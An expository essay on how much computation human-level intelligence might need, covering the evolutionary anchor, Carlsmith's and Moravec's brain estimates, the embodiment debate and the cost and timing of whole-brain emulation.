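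Ahuja and Schmidt prefer to assume that the Earth turned energy into computation no more efficiently than a human body does, and get an upper limit of $2 \times 10^{40}$. This figure is hard to reproduce. A body uses about 100 watts to support a brain of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and at that efficiency a billion years of Erdil's energy budget would give $4 \times 10^{46}$, so they must have deducted most of the energy first. As they point out, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so a simulation of evolution could need more computation than an upper limit on nature's own computation would suggest.

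### Evolution might have been lucky

All of these totals assume that a second run would produce intelligence again. If only a fraction $q$ of Earth-like planets ever do so, programmers should expect to need about $1/q$ runs, and the anchor becomes

$$\frac{10^{41}}{q}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

We can't infer $q$ directly from human history because of a selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one universe where intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and another where it evolves on one in $10^{1000}$. In both, everyone who tries to estimate $q$ lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

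Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. Every observer in either universe has an evolutionary history that succeeded, so the fact that yours did is no evidence about $q$. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for theories on which many observers exist. This counts against the barren universe by a factor of up to $10^{1000}$, and would rescue the evolutionary argument. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some people will find it objectionable to draw such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

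Other animals provide better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use separately from us, and crows and elephants are also clever. We would still be here to ask the question if octopuses were stupid, so the selection effect doesn't guarantee their intelligence.

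However, this evidence covers only part of the path to human-level intelligence. In slides on the same problem, Shulman lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the last step from a crow or chimpanzee may be hard, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually lucky kind of brain that was easy to extend. The third would be the least troublesome for programmers, who could start with a nervous system copied from a living animal. A hard final step would be worse, because they have no second example of how to take it.

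According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil estimates that such luck could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to $10^{47}$ FLOP. The estimate depends on a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which a few very unlikely steps fall, on average, at equal intervals through evolutionary history, so the last one would have occurred about 300 million years ago. Erdil argues that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter all appeared in the last 10 million years.

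### How much weight the anchor still has

Sempere thought his objection should change most people's forecasts by between 0.1% and 10%. The objection mattered to him because he had found the anchor unusually convincing, since it didn't depend on anyone's opinion of current AI. The forum commenter with the ten-metre squares was surprised that anyone relied on the anchor so heavily. If the true figure is a million times higher than $10^{41}$, forecasts that use $10^{41}$ only to mark the far end of a wide range would change little. But people who extrapolate computer prices until somebody can afford $10^{41}$ FLOP would have to move their date later by decades or more.

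Other critics want to give the anchor less weight or none. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn would cut its share of the forecast from 10% to 3%, because evolutionary algorithms are much less efficient than the methods AI developers use. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects all six anchors because he thinks progress comes from new kinds of algorithm, which nobody can foresee by adding up FLOP. Carl Shulman replied that researchers tend to find the good algorithms soon after the hardware for them exists. *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the dispute, compares Cotra's method to that of a Victorian who predicts spaceships from the trend in the size of ships.

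Two years after her report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Ahuja and Schmidt wrote in 2023 that the anchors had become less informative since she published them, because forecasters could by then extrapolate from the progress of real AI systems.

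## Whether general AI depends on this cost

The slowdown factors of brain simulations suggest a simple argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, must be a long way off:

1. General intelligence requires either a copy of the brain's mechanism or a body in a physically realistic world.
2. Computers simulate both far too slowly, and will go on doing so for decades.
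3. AGI is therefore decades away.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the claim that simulation is slow is partly true. Simulations of detailed neurons, turbulent air and single molecules run much slower than real time. But simulations of human-scale networks of very simple neurons come within a factor of about a hundred of real time, and simulations of rigid robots run faster than real time. The claim about what intelligence requires is easier to dispute.

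### From the retina to the whole brain

Matching what a brain does may take far less computation than copying how the brain does it. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimated the computation from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports on edges or movement in one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

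$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9\ \text{instructions per second}.$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ instructions per second for the whole brain.

The result depends heavily on the scaling method. By Moravec's own figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, so scaling by neuron count would multiply by only 1,000 and give $10^{12}$. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he had used neuron counts in an earlier estimate, with a larger ratio, and arrived at $10^{13}$.

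A computer running $10^{14}$ instructions per second has 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec wrote that this was probably not enough to simulate a real neuron, and he was right, since even a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 1 ms steps takes 4,000 FLOP per second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined output of about a thousand neurons without simulating any of them.

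He also predicted from price trends that a $10,000 computer would reach his earlier figure of $10^{13}$ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. The hardware arrived on time: in 2020, a V100 graphics processor cost about $10,000 and performed up to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. This was not enough to produce human-level intelligence, because somebody still had to find the right program.

### Carlsmith's four methods

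Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is a much more detailed attempt, written for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or getting a perfect score on the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), explains his four methods.

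He gives most weight to counting the signals between cells. A process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out or summarize everything else in the cell. The number of spikes arriving at synapses is

$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}\ \text{synapses}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1\ \text{spikes/s}) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{15}\ \text{per second}.$$

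Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arriving spike, which gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, and the upper end is about enough to simulate a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron without dendrites. For $10^{11}$ neurons, this gives the same total range. He expects learning to fit within that range too, though he is less sure of this. He doubts that other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, add much, because most are slower or less precise than spikes.

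Carlsmith's next method applies Moravec's approach to newer programs. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output take perhaps $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. This is far more than Moravec's edge detectors take, but the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Scaling these networks up to the size of the brain gives an estimate of $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, because the networks may use much more computation than the task needs.

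He made a similar calculation for the visual cortex. A network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories takes about $10^9$ FLOP per picture, or $10^{10}$ FLOP/s for ten pictures a second. In his middle estimate, matching people at this task takes 100 times as much computation, and the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain:

$$\frac{10^{10} \times 100}{0.0001\text{ to }0.001} = 10^{15}\text{ to }10^{16}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

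Carlsmith calls the inputs for the difficulty and the brain's share "very made-up".

A third approach uses the brain's energy supply. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, an ideal computer with the same power supply could perform no more than $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. This doesn't strictly limit the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because the brain doesn't perform FLOPs and, in theory, a very complicated computation can erase few bits. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than this, partly because several experts were confident that it doesn't.

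The last method compares how much information brains and computers move around. The research group AI Impacts counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one step along a connection in a network. It then used the ratio of FLOP/s to steps per second in supercomputers to estimate the brain's equivalent at $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this estimate but did not check it.

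He concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than $10^{21}$. The true requirement could be higher or lower than he estimates. If replacing each neuron took a deep network as elaborate as those of Beniaguev and colleagues, the total would be around $10^{21}$. But less computation might be enough, because many neurons may duplicate one another's work and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch.

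The experts disagreed partly about where the burden of proof lies. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want evidence before adding anything, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Neither side can prove its case with present data. The people Carlsmith spoke to were not a random sample, and he suspects that the selection favoured lower estimates.

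### Why function and copying give different numbers

Carlsmith avoids asking how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to a brain. He compares this to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. An engineer can work out how many bricks would make a bridge that carries the same traffic, but no particular number is equivalent to the steel. If the program must also work like a brain, we have to say how closely, and each level of the 2008 roadmap describes a different degree of similarity.

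His estimates cover only a system's inputs and outputs. They don't address consciousness or whether a copy would be the same person as the original.

A computer with enough processing power in this sense may still be unable to do the job. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are plentiful, but they were the main bottleneck in the simulations of the microcircuit and the human-scale networks. Programs that imitate a brain's function can use the hardware better, however, because they can turn most of their work into large matrix multiplications.

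### What one training run could buy

The table divides the estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP used to train Grok 4 by several estimates of the FLOP/s needed to run a human brain in real time. The results illustrate the difference between reproducing the brain's function and copying the brain itself.

| FLOP/s in real time | Basis of the estimate | Brain time for $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
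| $10^{13}$ | Function, bottom of Carlsmith's range | 1.6 million years |
| $10^{15}$ | Function, Carlsmith's best guess | 16,000 years |
| $10^{17}$ | Function, top of Carlsmith's range | 160 years |
| $10^{18}$ | Spiking network, as printed in the roadmap | 16 years |
| $10^{19}$ | Spiking network, corrected | 19 months |
| $10^{22}$ | Electrophysiology, as printed | 14 hours |
| $10^{25}$ | Metabolome | 50 seconds |

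If $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough, the computation used in the training run could have simulated 800 childhoods of twenty years each. A developer who knew how to make a program learn as efficiently as a child would then already have more than enough computing power. If AGI needs a model of every ion channel, the same amount of computation would simulate less than the first day of a newborn's life.

These figures count operations and ignore how efficiently a computer performs them. Training typically uses perhaps 40% of a processor's nominal capacity, whereas CerebroSim used about 1%. At CerebroSim's efficiency, the same machines would simulate about 400 years of brain activity in the same time, rather than the 16,000 in the table. The simulated years also couldn't all belong to one life. If the run lasted six months and each brain ran in real time, the 16,000 years would be split among 32,000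 brains.

A better argument starts with the computation needed for training, which doesn't depend on how slowly a computer simulates ion channels. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that takes $10^{10}$ FLOP to sort one picture but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times more. Computers might be able to run a brain-sized program long before anyone has enough computing power to find one. The computation needed for the search depends on the method, and re-running evolution is at the high extreme.

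### Systems without simulated neurons

Large language models also consist of units that their designers call neurons. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple formula to the sum. It has no voltage or ion channels and fires no spikes, so it is a much cruder thing than even a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The computation needed to run such a model is modest too. With 100 billion weights in use and 50 word fragments per second, both plausible values, a model performs about

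$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 50 = 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP/s},$$

the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

As of 2026, systems of this kind write large amounts of working software and solve mathematics problems that most professional mathematicians could not. Both are among the kinds of task that Carlsmith chose in 2020 to represent human ability. These results show that such work does not require simulating the brain's cells.

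Other parts of general intelligence may still require simulating brains, bodies or their surroundings. AI systems in 2026 make up facts, lose their way in long projects and need people to step in. Most also have fixed weights after release, so they don't go on learning from experience as a person does. But we can't tell what causes these problems just by observing them. Better memory, a different training method or more practice might fix any of them, and there is no particular reason to think that simulating sodium channels would.

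Language models learned from text that people wrote, so human brains had to exist first, but developers don't need to simulate a brain to build these models.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

The other defence of the argument from cost is that intelligence needs a body and realistic physics takes too much computation. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) argues that language alone is not enough because a sentence is only somebody's interpretation of reality. A language model asked whether a banana is safe to eat can describe the colour of a ripe one, but that explanation ultimately rests on people having eaten bananas of that colour without getting ill. Even an abstract plan has to respect physical limits, such as the height of a ceiling that a robot must fit under.

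They anticipate the objection that AGI could mean only high-level reasoning and planning, with movement left to robotics. They reply that the same logic could also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning. Early AI researchers tried that and found that their abstractions left out the hard part.

Tan and Jaiswal argue mainly that, because nobody agrees on a test for AGI, most careful researchers will be convinced it has been achieved only when a robot copes with the real world for a long time without help. They may be right, but an ability can exist before anyone has demonstrated it convincingly, so this doesn't show that a machine needs a body to become intelligent. In 2023 they could also point to language models' poor results on tests of common sense, but later models without bodies did much better on such tests.

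*A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) makes the stronger claim that an AI can gain true understanding only by acting in the world and finding out what happens. Its best evidence is a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein with pairs of kittens on a carousel. In each pair, one kitten moved the carousel by walking, while the other rode and saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked developed normal vision.

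The experiment is good evidence that kittens need to act to learn to see. However, the passive kitten also had a body. It lacked control over what it saw next, and a program can have that kind of control without simulated physics. An AI that writes code, runs it and reads the error messages is learning from the results of its own actions. Paolo and colleagues' definition of an embodied agent similarly includes a router that learns to manage traffic in a telephone network, and the definition Tan and Jaiswal use also allows virtual surroundings.

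If AGI does need a physical body, developers can build a real robot, and gravity, friction and turbulent air then require no computation. But real robots break, and they learn only in real time. OpenAI's simulated hand had 13,000 years of practice, which would take 13,000 real robot hands a year to collect. Developers can reduce the practice needed on real robots by using recordings of people at work, rigid-body simulators or learned world models.

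These substitutes have limits. In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) point out that even doors are so hard to simulate well that most game designers don't try to get their physics right. A developer can still start training in a crude simulation and finish on a real robot, so giving an AI a body doesn't require a simulator that gets everything right.

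### Reasoning about the world without simulating it

An intelligent machine also has to predict what will happen around it, which might seem to require an accurate physics simulator. Some psychologists think people have one. In one experiment, people looked at towers of blocks and judged whether the towers would fall and in which direction. Their answers fitted a model that simulates the blocks' motion under Newton's laws many times, with slightly different starting positions.

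Davis and colleagues accept that people sometimes use something like simulation, but argue that it can't explain most physical reasoning. If somebody puts objects into a box, closes the lid and shakes it hard, simulating the result becomes more difficult with every object added. A person can instead rely on knowing that things stay inside a closed container, a rule that works for any number of objects and takes almost no computation.

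Simulation also needs a complete description of the starting state, which people seldom have. Davis and colleagues imagine a locked suitcase that an airline loses on the way to Chicago and finds in Dallas three days later, battered but still locked. Its owner can be sure that the shirt she packed is inside, although nobody knows enough about what happened to the suitcase to simulate it. Similarly, one can conclude that an eel is still in a closed tank without knowing how eels swim, which a simulation would require.

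People's mistakes are further evidence for this. In experiments by some of the same researchers, people had trouble keeping track of ten objects and often failed to notice when one or two appeared or vanished. They also sometimes judged two events together to be more likely than one of the two. A simulator can't make this mistake, because if a ball hits both the wall and the box in 30 runs out of 100, it hits the box in at least 30.

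All this evidence concerns human minds, and a machine might work differently, but it shows that one general intelligence can work without accurate physics. Simulating every eddy of air in a room takes about $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, more than most estimates of the whole brain's computation, yet anyone can tell that coffee spilled in one office won't end up in the next. Catching a ball or threading a needle probably requires something closer to simulation, but only of a few objects for about a second.

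A different argument holds that having a physical form brings costs that complexity theory ignores. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are, counts how the number of steps and the amount of memory grow with the size of a problem. It usually treats all steps alike, although moving a bit across a chip can take much more energy than flipping it. The wiring itself can become a problem. If $n$ processors sit in a circle on a flat surface and straight wires join every pair, the numbers of wires and crossings are

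$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}.$$

If every processor is wired to every other, seven processors have 21 wires and 35 crossings, while a hundred have 4,950 wires and almost four million crossings. If messages have to wait for each other at the crossings, the waiting will eventually take longer than the calculation as processors are added. A living body must also cope with heat, noise and damage, and respond in time.

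Brain simulations run into several of these physical constraints, but engineers get around wire crossings by stacking wires in layers and letting messages share routes, as CerebroSim does with its virtual grid. Every physical computer faces these constraints, whether it simulates a brain, runs a language model or controls a robot. They are a reason to distrust estimates that count only FLOP, but they don't show that intelligence needs a body. The people who raise them are mostly interested in whether a digital computer could be conscious.

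### What a slow copy would be worth

Emulation, unlike AGI in general, can't avoid the computation that simulation requires. But the definition of an emulation doesn't specify how fast it has to run. A copy of a human brain that ran a thousand times slower than life would still be a success, and it would show that a computer can have general intelligence by this route. Neuroscientists could stop it, inspect any synapse and repeat the same moment with one thing changed.

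The copy would be nearly useless for anything else. A reply that takes a person one minute would take the copy 17 hours, and an hour's conversation would take six weeks.

Even an emulation that ran in real time would be expensive. The 2025 estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes for a human brain equals the memory of 12,500 to 37,500 H100 processors, at 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per processor, one hour of thought would cost $25,000 to $75,000, while a senior professional might charge $200 for an hour's work. Each tenfold slowdown would make an hour of the emulation's thought ten times more expensive.

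The copy also could not run much faster than a person on that hardware. With 20,000 processors, each would hold 4.3 million neurons. Simulating a neuron as five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments takes 600 FLOP per step, so each processor would need $2.6 \times 10^9$ FLOP per step. An H100's nominal $10^{15}$ FLOP/s applies only to matrix multiplication, and its speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. It would therefore take 39 microseconds to compute one step, which covers 100 microseconds of biological time. The copy would run about 2.6 times as fast as a person, not counting the time needed to deliver spikes.

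Engineers could try to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, as Beniaguev and colleagues did for a single cell. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, this could reduce the computation by a factor of thousands. The network could probably learn to imitate the next few seconds of behaviour. But to learn how a person's beliefs change over several years, it would need examples that last for years, and the slow emulation would have to produce them first. The network would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it would only match outputs.

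### Whether emulation could come first

Forecasts for human emulation, such as the median of 2064 from Sandberg's model, are mostly later than forecasts for AGI. As of 2026, people who follow both fields mostly expect AGI to arrive first, often within five to ten years. Zanichelli and colleagues counted fewer than 500 people worldwide who work specifically on brain emulation.

Much more money for emulation could in principle change the order. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while spending on emulation is probably in the tens of millions. But there is little sign of such an investment, and some of the work would be slow however much was spent.

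More plausibly, other AI will lead to brain emulation. In a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, correcting the computer's errors took more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, which is more than any workforce could do, though an AI might manage it. AI could also design experiments and find faster ways to simulate the cells.

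Even an AI far more capable than any scientist could not speed up the chemistry much. Preparing the brain tissue takes several weeks, and nerve cells grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can measure how they learn. Scanning a human brain in one year would take roughly 16,000 fast microscopes of a kind that doesn't yet exist at the required resolution. Since scanning destroys the brain, a sensible team would test everything on mice first. With the AI's help, the whole project would probably still take a year or more, and six months would be very optimistic.

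An emulation that arrived a year after AGI would have little commercial use, because a purpose-built AI could do nearly any intellectual job for far less money. Supporters argue that emulations would still be useful because they would start out with human values, so people could copy somebody they trust and let the copies supervise more dangerous systems. Sceptics answer that this trust depends on getting the rules of learning exactly right. Drugs and lack of sleep alter learning at synapses and can also change a person's judgement, so a copy with slightly wrong rules might gradually become a different person.

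The plan makes most sense if governments agree to halt the development of more powerful AI and use the time to build emulations. Speed would then matter a great deal, because an emulation that ran a hundred times slower than real time would get only about five weeks of thinking done in a ten-year halt, even if it were ready on the first day.
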